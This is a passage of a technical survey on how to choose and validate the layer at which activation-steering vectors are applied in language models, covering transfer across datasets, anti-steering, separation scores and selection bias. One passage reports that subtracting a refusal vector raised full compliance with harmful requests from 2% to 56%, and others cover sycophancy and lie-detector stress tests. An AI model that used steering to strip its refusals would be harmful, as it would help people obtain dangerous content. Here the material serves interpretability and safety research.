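Steering at an early layer could have opposite effects on affirmative and negated statements. If the early direction represents "this city and this country belong together" and later layers combine that with "not", adding the vector would make later layers represent an affirmative statement as true and a negated one as false. The choice of layer would cause this anti-steering on negated statements, and a middle-layer vector should avoid it. This is a prediction from the probe results, and steering at L7 and L16 on both kinds of statement could test it.

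A direction may still be useful for steering on a new dataset when a probe based on it classifies that data poorly. Li and colleagues chose heads and directions on TruthfulQA, and steering with them improved accuracy on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Probes trained on TruthfulQA averaged close to chance across eight datasets that included these two. The comparison is loose because the two results come from different models, the steering gains were small, and the probe figures are averages over all eight datasets. But a misplaced cut-off can ruin a probe's accuracy without affecting steering, which uses only the direction.

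Ying and colleagues ran one steering experiment. At layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they added either a general truth direction or one of 14 domain-specific directions, then asked 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, because it raised the wrong answer's log-probability more than the correct answer's.

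The best direction for reading across domains was therefore not the best for steering. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of domain-specific ones, and that only the domain-specific ones affect the output. The effects are small, since a change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05. The test also favoured the domain-specific directions, because many of them came from factual datasets, while the general direction mixed in variation from sycophancy. The sycophancy direction did even worse than the general one on these questions. The main comparison used a single layer and strength, so it cannot show whether the general direction would have helped at another layer.

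## What happens when steering is tried across many datasets

Truth probes often fail on new data, but steering may still work where a probe fails, so steering has to be tested directly on many datasets. Researchers have run several such experiments, and in all of them steering worked poorly on some datasets. A poor result can have any of three causes, and choosing another layer fixes only one of them.

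### Three reasons for a bad result

Suppose a researcher chooses a layer and builds a steering vector on dataset A, then tries to steer on dataset B. The vector may not transfer, because it contains cues that mean something else in B. The layer may not transfer, in which case even a vector built from B works badly at that layer, while another layer would work well. Or the concept may be unsteerable in B, so no layer gives a useful effect.

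Three measurements on B tell these apart. The effects below are invented, on a scale where 1 is full success.

| Cause of the failure | Old layer, old vector ($E_1$) | Old layer, rebuilt vector ($E_2$) | Best layer, rebuilt vector ($E_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector does not transfer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Layer does not transfer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Concept is unsteerable | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The shortfall splits exactly into a part due to the old vector and a part due to the old layer:

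$$E_3 - E_1 = (E_2 - E_1) + (E_3 - E_2).$$

The researcher has to tune the steering strength for every column, because a bad strength can look like any of the three failures. "Unsteerable" also means only that vectors built in a particular way don't work. Most experiments measure just one or two of these columns, so their failures could have more than one explanation.

### The missing test

The most direct way to test whether a layer score transfers would be to rank the layers by correlation on one benchmark, steer at the top-ranked layer on several other benchmarks, and compare the results with a sweep over all layers on each. No published study appears to have done this.

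Hundia and colleagues come closest to testing whether a chosen layer transfers. They recompute $d'$ for every model, behaviour and answer format, so their results support reusing the score but don't show whether the layer it picked can be reused. Their data could answer part of that question without any new steering. For each behaviour, they have the layer with the highest $d'$ in the multiple-choice format and a complete sweep of layers in free text. Looking up the multiple-choice layer in the free-text sweep would show how much of the best effect remains when the format changes.

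Li and colleagues got modest gains on three other benchmarks using heads and vectors from TruthfulQA, but they measured only $E_1$ and compared it with no steering. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trained a separate probe of answer correctness at each layer of DeepSeek 7B Chat and then steered at each one. Steering at L17 to L21 gave the largest gains in accuracy and in calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy), while steering at L0 to L6 made the model less accurate than it was without steering. These results come from a sweep over every layer, so they don't test a layer score.

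### Forty datasets at one layer

In 2024, Tan and colleagues ran the largest early test of steering across datasets, using 40 multiple-choice datasets. Most came from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of questions about a model's personality, opinions and attitudes to power or shutdown. The researchers built each steering vector from 40% of a dataset, used 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 50%.

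The researchers chose the layer by steering at each one on the validation data. For each model, the same layer worked best on many datasets, so they used layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat in all later experiments. At each layer they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, plotted the average logit difference against the strength, and took the slope of the best-fitting line, which they call steerability. A steerability of 1 means that each unit of strength raises the logit of the matching answer by 1 relative to the other answer.

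Using the same layer for every dataset could have made some datasets look unsteerable when they only needed a different layer. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the layer sweep on the datasets where steering had worked worst. They report in the text that the best layer stayed the same, but in the figure caption they claim this only for "almost all" of these datasets. Either way, the choice of layer explains few of the failures. The height of the curves matters more here than where they peak, because when steering has almost no effect at any layer, the best layer can be due to chance. The sweep covered only one kind of vector, a difference of means added at the last token.

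The best layer was stable across datasets but varied between models. In sweeps on two further models, it was layer 30 in Llama 2 70B and layer 14 in Gemma 2 2B. Across all four models, the best layer ranged from 38% of the way through the network (Llama 2 70B) to 54% (Gemma 2 2B).

### Why an average can hide anti-steering

The effect of steering varied widely between inputs in the same dataset. In several datasets, steering moved almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction. When steering worked well on average, as in a dataset on corrigibility, the effects tended to form a single cluster. When it worked badly, they more often formed two clusters far apart, and in some of these datasets the effects in one cluster were negative.

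The answer format is part of the cause. Tan and colleagues randomised the answer letters, but the models were still easier to steer towards one letter, and which letter depended on the dataset. In the yes-or-no datasets, the models were generally easier to steer towards "yes".

A simple model shows how this could produce two clusters. Suppose that adding the vector raises the logit of the matching answer by $s$ relative to the other answer, and also pushes the model towards the letter B by $c$, whatever the question. The total change is

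$$\Delta = \begin{cases} s + c & \text{if the matching answer is B,}\\ s - c & \text{if the matching answer is A.}\end{cases}$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $c = 2$, half the inputs change by +2.5 and the other half by −1.5. The average change is +0.5, so the vector seems to work even though it anti-steers half of the inputs. The letter and the choice of "yes" or "no" explained a large share of the variation in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

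A sweep usually ranks layers by their average effect, in which $c$ cancels out, so the best layer on average may not be the most reliable. A layer with $s = 0.4$ and $c = 0$ would steer every input correctly and still rank below the layer in the example. Tan and colleagues studied anti-steering only at their fixed layers, so it remains unclear how much the problem changes with depth.

### Steering under a changed prompt

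Tan and colleagues also built vectors with one prompt and used them with another. They made the new prompts by adding a sentence for or against the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", either in the system message (the standing instructions before a conversation) or before the question.

When steering worked well on a dataset under the original prompt, it usually worked well under the changed prompts too. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen, and the vectors for several concepts transferred badly.

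To measure transfer, they divided the steerability of the old vector by that of a vector rebuilt under the new prompt, with both applied at the same layer. This ratio is $E_1/E_2$ in the notation above, and it isolates the loss from reusing the old vector. They kept L13 and L21 throughout, so the ratio would be the same even if another layer had become far better under the new prompt.

Vectors transferred better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen between this ratio and the difference in unsteered behaviour. The finding is still inconvenient, because people mostly want to steer a model when it is not behaving as they would like. This was also an easy test of transfer, because the questions, answers and format stayed the same, and moving to a different benchmark would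 normally change all three.

How well steering worked depended more on the dataset than on the model. Steering tended to work well in Qwen on the same datasets where it worked well in Llama (a rank correlation of 0.77), although the two models differ in size, architecture and training data.

### Whether separation predicts which datasets steer well

If the dataset matters so much, some property of its activations might predict whether steering will work. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for such a property in 36 of the multiple-choice datasets. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and, following Tan et al., steered only at layer 13, so their results compare datasets but don't show which layer works best on any one of them.

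Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. A higher separation index $d'$ predicted a larger steering effect and fewer such inputs, as did closer agreement between the pairs' differences and the steering vector (LayerNavigator's consistency term).

The link between $d'$ and effect size comes partly from the method. In most of the experiments, Braun and colleagues added the raw difference of means at a strength of 1, and the length of that vector is the gap $D$ in the formula for $d'$. A dataset with a larger gap is therefore steered more strongly, and its effect would tend to be larger even if separation had nothing to do with reliability. When steering is weak, the length of the vector doesn't change the sign of the effect, so the lower rate of anti-steering in well-separated datasets is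 better evidence that separation is related to reliability.

They also built vectors from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a final answer. Vectors for the same dataset could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet all seven types steered about equally well. This can happen because two vectors will steer alike if they share the part that later layers turn into a difference between the answers' logits, even if the rest differs. A low cosine similarity between vectors from two datasets is therefore weak evidence that one won't transfer to the other dataset.

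In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same 36 datasets, Braun (2025) argues that steering fails on behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. A steering vector shifts every activation along the same straight line, which is too simple for these behaviours. The published correlations at L13 fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that some behaviours are poorly separated at L13 and well separated at other layers. The repeated sweep on the worst datasets makes the simpler explanation less likely for this model.

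Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) report in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that simple separation scores correlate strongly with steerability, even after controlling for the layer and the dataset. Without the control for layer, the correlation could arise because separation and steering are both better in the middle of a network. They also ran a synthetic experiment in which they knew each feature's true direction, and found that the direction estimated from the data was closer to the true one when the classes were better separated.

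Separation is more useful for some purposes than others, though. Hundia and colleagues tried to use activations to tell whether steering had worked on each input. They ran the steered answer back through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint between the class means its activation fell on. In multiple choice, this check agreed almost perfectly with the actual answers for myopic reward, corrigibility and hallucination, the behaviours with the highest peak $d'$. The Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was between 0.92 and 1.00 for these behaviours, but between −0.07 and 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy. In free text, the results were inconsistent.

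For hallucination, the best-separated layer was excellent for reading what the model had just answered but comparatively poor for steering.

### The study that found no relationship

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing styles, roles such as pirate, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They found no significant correlation between separation and steering performance (correlation −0.045, rank correlation −0.122).

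The result contradicts the studies above less than it seems to, because the measures are different.

| | Braun and colleagues | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 36 multiple-choice datasets | 50 behaviours in free text |
| Model and layer | Llama 2 7B Chat, L13 | Llama 3.1 8B, L15 |
| Separation | Gap between the classes, divided by the spread within them | Size of the gap alone |
| Steering outcome | Change in logit difference, and share of inputs anti-steered | Judge's score for the trait in the steered text |

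Leaving out the spread can reverse a ranking. A behaviour with a gap of 10 and a spread of 10 has a $d'$ of 1, while one with a gap of 2 and a spread of 0.5 has a $d'$ of 4, so the first ranks higher by raw gap but lower by $d'$. Bas and Novak also describe their measure in two ways, once as the difference between activations and once as the difference between the judge's trait scores for the positive and negative examples, which would not be a property of the activations.

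If they did use the activations, sampling noise is another problem. Let $\hat v$ be the vector estimated from $N$ examples per class and $v$ the true difference of means. With independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $d$ coordinates,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat v\rVert^2 = \lVert v\rVert^2 + \frac{2d\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Small samples therefore make the gap look larger than it is. Bas and Novak saw a similar pattern. As they added examples, the raw difference shrank, while steering improved and remained effective at higher strengths.

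Another difference is that Braun et al. measured how much steering changed the output, whereas the judge's score measures how strongly the trait appears in the steered text. A chat model that is already agreeable will score well on agreeableness even if the vector does nothing. With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong positive relationship for this measure but not a weak one.

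The same study compared steering with prompting the model to imitate a trait or person. On a scale of 0 to 100, steering did slightly better for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 for a prompted Llama) and much worse for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak conclude that steering can bring out a model's dispositions but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. They may be right, but they steered every behaviour at layer 15 and acknowledge that different behaviours may be represented at different depths. Without a sweep across layers, their results don't show whether steering works poorly for public figures at every layer or only at layer 15.

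### How far the best layer moves

Tan et al. found that one layer per model was good enough for nearly every dataset. Robertson et al. found instead that the layers where steering worked depended heavily on the concept. They warn that testing at a fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when a strong intervention exists at another layer.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, give a table of the best layers for four tasks in three models. Their method is based on how the model's loss curves as the steering vector changes. Small changes to the vector cause large, erratic changes in the output along "sharp" directions, but little change along "flat" ones. For the table, they kept only the part of each difference-of-means vector that lay along the flattest directions and rescaled it to the original length.

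The percentage below is the share of inputs for which the unwanted token remained more likely than the wanted one, averaged over ten steering strengths, so lower is better. Azizi and colleagues call this the anti-steer rate. It differs from anti-steering in Tan et al. because an input counts even if steering raised the probability of the wanted token, as long as that token remained less likely than the unwanted one.

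| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | L21, 0% (tried 7, 14, 21) | L16, 50% (tried 8, 16, 24) | L15, 47% (tried 8, 15, 21) |
| Sycophancy | L14, 50% (tried 10, 14, 16) | L14, 25% (tried 10, 14, 16) | L19, 59% (tried 19, 20, 21) |
| Toxicity | L10, 36% (tried 10, 16, 22) | L20, 63% (tried 10, 12, 20) | L21, 66% (tried 8, 15, 21) |
| Refusal | L20, 71% (tried 10, 16, 20) | L10, 31% (tried 10, 16, 20) | L8, 25% (tried 8, 10, 12) |

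The best layer varies between tasks partly because different layers were tried for each. In Mistral, the only layers tried for sycophancy were L19, L20 and L21, and none later than L12 was tried for refusal. The comparison between toxicity and refusal in Llama is cleaner because L10 and L20 were tried for both. Toxicity steered better at L20 and refusal at L10. In Qwen, L10 was best for toxicity and L20 for refusal, so a rule learned from one model about which task needs the later layer would have been wrong for the other.

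Each task had 100 test prompts, so a small advantage could still be due to chance. In four of the twelve cases, the unwanted token still scored higher on most inputs even when steering at the best layer.

The disagreement with Tan et al. may arise because all of their datasets used the same answer format. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues showing that, on multiple-choice questions, each model starts to promote the answer tokens at particular layers. If a vector works best just before those layers, the best layer will be similar for any concept tested with A/B answers. Robertson et al. measured concepts in free text, where there is no single answer letter to determine the best layer. Sweeping the layers for the same concepts in both formats could test this explanation.

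### When a bad vector or strength looks like a bad layer

Azizi and colleagues also show that a layer can look unsuitable for steering when the problem is the vector. They removed the 15 sharpest directions from the ordinary difference-of-means vector, which took away only 1% to 5% of its squared length. At L10 of Qwen, the ordinary refusal vector was meant to make the model refuse harmful requests more often, but it cut refusals from 78% to 44%. With those directions removed, the vector raised refusals to 98% at the same layer and strength.

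They describe the ordinary vector as inverted, meaning it points away from refusal, but their own controls suggest a different explanation. Subtracting an inverted vector should increase refusals, but subtracting this one gave 68%, which is also below the unsteered 78%. Both tests used a strength of 5. In a separate jailbreaking test at a strength of 3, subtracting the ordinary vector at the same layer raised full compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 56%, as expected if the vector points towards refusal. A strength of 5 may have been too high for the ordinary vector, and removing the sharp directions may have made that strength usable.

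### Replication across 36 models

Da Silva and colleagues tested whether steering results hold for models beyond the few in the original papers, using up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. All three methods they tested depend on choosing a layer, but none uses a vector built from contrast pairs, so the results are only indirect evidence about the methods above.

Two of the methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals, a model can use the pattern to complete the next pair. A task vector is the activation at one layer from such a prompt. It replaces the activation at the same layer in a prompt without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the researcher adds it at one layer. The tests covered 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals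 and translation. Each method used the best layer for each model–task combination. The table gives the share of combinations in which each method reached a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five worked examples.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, searching over heads and strengths | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

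In about a quarter of the combinations, no layer, strength or number of heads brought a function vector to even half the accuracy of a prompt with examples, so no method of scoring layers could have fixed these failures. The figures are also a best case, because Da Silva and colleagues took the maximum over all the settings.

Where the methods worked, the best layers varied widely across models and tasks. Task vectors often performed well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so using them at the wrong layer would lose most of the benefit. Da Silva et al. looked for an explanation in the models' architecture, such as the number of layers or attention heads, but found no clear pattern.

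The remaining method, DoLa, compares the model's final predictions with those the logit lens reads from an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability rose between the two. From a set of candidate layers, a formula selects the one whose predictions differ most from the final ones. The original paper reported gains in truthfulness for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva et al. tested DoLa on ten models using TruthfulQA. Accuracy at choosing the single correct answer rose in two (Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B), stayed the same in five and fell in three. The largest drop was from 44% to 39%, in Qwen 2 72B.

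DoLa relies on factual knowledge building up gradually through the layers. In the models that Da Silva et al. examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then jumped at the same layer, so comparing early and late layers revealed little about which answer was correct. A rule for choosing layers can therefore fail when a new model lacks the pattern it depends on.

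### An honesty vector that carried over

The strongest counterexample to these failures is a 2026 experiment that steered Llama 3.3 70B with an honesty vector at layer 26, chosen by a layer sweep. Steering raised the model's honesty on MASK, a benchmark of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, from 53.6% to 81.2%. It also worked in three other settings, though the model lost some general capability.

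An improvement of 27.6 points that extends beyond one benchmark is unlikely to be a quirk of the data. It supports choosing a layer by its steering effect, which the sweep measured directly, but it doesn't show whether a correlation score would have picked L26. Success in the further settings also corresponds to a good $E_1$, but another layer might have done better in any of them. Only a new sweep in each setting could show whether one would.

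In Llama, the best layer for steering honesty was L26 of 80, about a third of the way through the network. The best depth was different in Qwen, so the result doesn't support a general rule that honesty is best steered about a third of the way through.

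## How to test whether a chosen layer will hold up on new data

A sweep, such as the one that picked L26 for honesty, measures the steering effect directly, but its top-scoring layer may rank first by luck. The layer with the highest probe accuracy or $d'$ may also rank first by luck. An advantage due to luck won't carry over to new data, and a real advantage may not either if it is specific to the first dataset.

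### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 0.90 at every one of 32 layers, and a researcher scores each layer on 100 examples. Each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/100} = 0.03$. If the errors at different layers are independent, the highest of the 32 scores will be near 0.96 on average. The top-scoring layer therefore looks about six points better than it is, and its expected score on new examples is 0.90.

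For $K$ equally good layers with true accuracy $p$ and standard error $e$, the expected top score is about

$$p + \kappa_K\, e\,\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors at any two layers and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard bell curve (1.16 for five draws, 2.07 for 32). Real layers have correlated errors. The researcher scores them all on the same examples, and neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a confusing question tends to fool the probe at many layers at once. With $\rho = 0.8$, the expected top score falls from 0.96 to about 0.93.

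Searching over steering strengths as well as layers inflates the best candidate's score further. Testing five strengths at each of 32 layers gives 160 candidates. If each had a true success rate of 0.90 and independent errors, the best would score about 0.97.

Layers usually do differ, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) deals with choosing among proposed changes to a model, but its formula applies here too. When the selection examples are fresh, the best-measured candidate overstates its true value by

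$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the measured scores and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. If the real differences and the errors both have a spread of 0.03, then $\sigma = 0.042$ and $h^2 = 0.5$. The best of 32 layers will measure about 0.088 above the average layer, and half of that lead is real. It's still a sensible layer to choose, but its score is exaggerated.

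The usual remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much this matters for models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer by its test score instead of its validation score raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. It also reversed a conclusion in nine cases, where the layer chosen on validation data did worse than the output layer. The layer with the best test score can never do worse than the output layer, because the output layer is one of the candidates. Luck may not explain all of the 0.034, because most of the datasets were split by person, and the best layer for the people in the validation set may have differed from the best layer for those in the test set.

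Hundia and colleagues chose layers and strengths on 50 validation examples and reported accuracy on 50 others, so selection did not inflate their multiple-choice results. But a score of 0.80 on 50 examples has a standard error of 0.057, which is larger than the median accuracy gap (0.04) between the layer with the highest $d'$ and the best layer in the sweep. For sycophancy in Llama, the best layer raised accuracy from 0.86 to 0.88, which is one more correct answer out of 50. The layer with the highest $d'$ scored 0.82, so it recovered −200% of the best layer's gain, but that gain may be due to chance.

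*Where Steering Signals Come From* searches more widely. It tries four depths for reading the activations, four for adding the vector, and a range of strengths, then keeps the best score. It warns that these scores may overstate how well a single setting chosen in advance would do.

The researchers split the questions at random five times, each time choosing all the settings on one part and reporting scores on the other. On the full grid, vectors from the last token of an instruction had beaten vectors averaged over an answer by 0.22 in Llama, 0.31 in Qwen and 0.31 in Gemma. On held-out questions, the advantages were 0.20, 0.29 and 0.28, so the result of the comparison still holds. These differences reveal little about how inflated the individual scores were, because both kinds of vector went through the same search and most of the inflation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

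### When many layers nearly tie

Luck matters most when the score curve is flat, meaning that many layers score almost the same. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about picking the best option in randomised experiments, found in simulations that the winner's value was overstated most with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties. There was little overstatement to correct when one option was clearly best.

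A curve can be flat because the task is too easy. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for social bias in GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On the easiest data, they were almost perfect at every depth. On more varied data the layers did differ, and the best was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias. A researcher who had picked the top layer from the easy data would have learned nothing about where to look on the harder data. (Sadeghi and Becker's probe curves, nearly flat from three-eighths of the depth upward, call for the same caution.)

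Steering curves can also be flat because steering doesn't work at any layer. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, steered models towards explaining things by analogy. In three Gemma 2 base models, which had no instruction training, steering hardly helped at any layer. Each model still had a highest-scoring layer (L2, L5 and L0), with scores between 1.36 and 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 5, but these layer numbers probably mean very little.

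In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) trained a probe to tell anger from joy at each of the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B Instruct, then steered at the three layers where its accuracy rose most from the layer before. They used three layers instead of one because, they argue, accuracy at a single layer is noisy, and one chance spike can decide which layer ranks first. They acknowledge that three is a rule of thumb they did not optimise.

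The worry about noise is justified, but ranking layers by jumps in accuracy makes the noise worse. By Choi and Weber's published counts, each accuracy rests on about 90 test examples, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 when accuracy is near 0.90. A jump is the difference between two such scores, so its standard error is about 0.04 if the errors are independent. The rule also doesn't require the chosen layers to be close together, so three large jumps could be three separate lucky spikes. Averaging each layer's score with its neighbours' scores would deal with spikes more directly. Steering clearly changed the tone of the text, and Choi and Weber mention that steering a large share of the layers made it incoherent. But they report no comparison with other small sets of layers, so the result doesn't show that their rule picks good ones.

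Resampling shows how flat a curve is. The researcher draws a new set of examples from the old one, with replacement, picks the top layer again, and repeats this a thousand times. If L14 is picked 90% of the time, the data favour L14. If eight layers are each picked about 12% of the time, the data favour a region but don't show which layer in it is best.

When the performance curve is flat across several layers, any of them will do for the dataset that produced the curve. But those layers can perform very differently on another dataset, so choosing among them at random gives up the chance to pick one that works on both.

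### A layer sweep, step by step

Xu's experiment covers seven base models and their seven instruction-tuned versions, and most of its procedure is worth copying.

1. Split the data into separate parts for building the vector, choosing the layer and reporting the result. Xu took 1,000 topics from Reddit forums where people ask for explanations and divided them 600, 100 and 300.
2. Build a vector at every layer. Xu used the difference of means between prompts asking for an analogy and prompts asking for a technical explanation, read at the last token.
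3. Check what else the vector contains. At high strengths Xu's vector made the model repeat "imagine" over and over, so Xu removed the parts of it that directly promote such words.
4. Steer at every layer on the prompts set aside for choosing, and grade the answers. A separate model, Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, rated analogy, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5, and Xu combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which punishes a low score on any of them. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 average 3.67 but have a harmonic mean of only 2.14.
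5. Keep the layer with the highest score and steer there on the test prompts.

In Gemma 2 9B Instruct, steering at the chosen layer, layer 18, raised the test score from 3.22 to 3.94. Steering with random vectors of the same length left the score at about 3.22, so the gain came from the vector's direction and not just from disturbing the model.

The last step is flawed because Xu chose the strength on the test prompts, trying five and reporting the best. If all five were equally good, the best would look better than it is by up to 1.16 standard errors, or about 0.07. That hardly matters for Gemma's gain of 0.71, but it is almost half of Llama's gain of 0.15. Choosing the strength in step 4, along with the layer, would avoid the problem.

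Xu also compared the swept layers with the layer chosen by a rule that needs no steering. The analogy vector's direction changes quickly from layer to layer early in the model and more slowly later, and the rule picks the layer where this slowdown happens.

| Model | Base, sweep | Base, rule | Instruct, sweep | Instruct, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | L2 | L18 | L9 | L20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | L5 | L26 | L18 | L28 |
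| Gemma 2 27B | L0 | L25 | L16 | L24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L15 | L18 | L11 | L19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | L18 | L24 | L18 | L24 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | L29 | L32 | L24 | L32 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | L45 | L48 | L25 | L46 |

Xu writes that the best layers consistently fall near the transition, but in all 14 models the rule picks a layer 3 to 25 layers after the best one. Without the three flat Gemma base models, the range is still 3 to 21. Subtracting eight layers, the median gap in the instruction-tuned models, might correct the error in some models but would still miss the best layer by 13 in the largest Qwen.

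The distance in layers doesn't measure how much steering effect the rule would lose. If L18 and L28 of Gemma 9B steer about equally well, a gap of ten layers makes little difference. Xu reports one test around the transition in that model, counting words such as "like" and "imagine" in the steered text. L29 did best with three such words, against one or two at the other layers listed. These counts differ little, and the list starts at L28, so it leaves out the layer that the sweep chose.

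### Testing on a dataset that played no part in the choice

Testing on held-out examples from the same dataset helps show whether a layer scored well by chance, but not whether it works only on that dataset. To check that, the researcher has to hold out whole datasets. With three datasets, the researcher chooses a layer and steering strength using two of them, then measures the steering effect on the third without changing either setting. The researcher repeats this until each dataset has been held out once.

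*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) uses this kind of rotation for a different problem, identifying the subject matter a model was fine-tuned on. The researchers fixed the data splits, classifiers and scoring script before training the models, and ran the final script once, so they could not adjust the analysis after a disappointing result. They also estimated uncertainty by resampling whole datasets. Resampling whole datasets also suits tests of layer choice, because a thousand prompts from each of three datasets still give only three observations of how well a layer transfers.

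To test the layer alone, the researcher rebuilds the steering vector from a training portion of the unseen dataset. The rebuilt vector may be longer than the original, so the same $\alpha$ would steer more strongly. To correct for this, the researcher can set the added vector's length to a fixed share of the activation's length, or choose strengths that produce equal side effects. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) takes the second approach, comparing methods at strengths that change next-token predictions equally on development text.

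The effects below are invented examples in which the vector is rebuilt for each dataset. A negative number means that steering moved the output the wrong way on average.

| Layer | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.18 | −0.10 |
| L15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| L20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

A researcher who has only dataset A picks L10. On B, L10 reaches 0.05 while the best layer reaches 0.50, a gap of 0.45. On C, L10 is again 0.45 below the best layer, and it steers the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. L15 is not the best layer on A or B, but it is only 0.10 below the best layer on B and matches the best layer on C.

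Now apply the rotation. Whichever dataset is held out, L15 has the highest average on the other two. It loses 0.15 when A is the unseen dataset, 0.10 for B and 0 for C. These are the average losses under different rules for choosing the layer:

| Rule for choosing the layer | Average loss on the unseen dataset |
|---|---|
| Best layer on one other dataset | 0.27 |
| A random layer | 0.18 |
| Best average on the two other datasets | 0.08 |
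| Always L15 | 0.08 |

Choosing a layer on a single dataset does worse here than choosing one at random. Choosing on two datasets does much better, but it picks L15, the middle layer of a 32-layer model, so always steering at the middle layer would have done equally well without any search. Without these comparisons, a test that reports only the effect at the chosen layer would show that steering works on new data, but not that the choice of layer was the reason. The effect might instead come from the vector, or from the model being steerable at almost any layer.

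*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) is a good example of how to use random controls. On 80 held-out questions, it compares attention heads selected for their supposed role in social bias with the remaining heads and with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. Ten sets is few, because a useless choice has a one in eleven chance of beating them all. A researcher who has chosen a layer can usually compare it with every other layer. Random directions at the chosen layer are also necessary, as Xu's experiment illustrates.

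Like any layer chosen for its high score, the best layer on the unseen dataset needs to be scored on prompts that weren't used to choose it. Otherwise, luck will make its score too high, and the gap between it and the frozen layer will look larger than it is.

The datasets also have to differ in ways that could make the chosen layer fail. Three sets of A/B questions about personality might share both a format and its cues. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* builds tests in which a suspected cue points away from the truth. In one, the model is told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer is in round brackets and only the wrong answer is in square ones. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests of this kind. A steering researcher could add a dataset like this to the rotation for each cue they suspect.

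### Choosing by the average or by the worst case

L15 is the best layer in the example by both average and worst result, but the two criteria can favor different layers. If L25 had effects of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.00, its average of 0.45 would beat L15's 0.40, even though it would have no effect on dataset C. The average is the better guide if the datasets resemble the expected use and an occasional failure would do little harm. If the vector is meant to stop a model from helping with something dangerous, L15 is the better choice.

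Effects must also be on a common scale before they are averaged. Otherwise, a judge's rating from 1 to 10 would outweigh a change in probability. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by ranking the layers on each of five measures of generated code, using a tenth of each dataset, and choosing the layer with the best average rank. However, ranking ignores the size of the differences between layers, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 0.50.

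If layers are compared by their worst result, one unsteerable dataset can decide the choice. Suppose there is also a dataset D, where L10, L15 and L20 have effects of 0.02, 0.00 and 0.01. The worst result is now 0.00 for L15 and 0.01 for L20, so L20 would be chosen because of a difference that is almost certainly noise. Comparing how far each layer falls below the best layer on each dataset, and using the largest gap, avoids this. L15 is never more than 0.15 below the best layer, while L20 is 0.30 below it on A.

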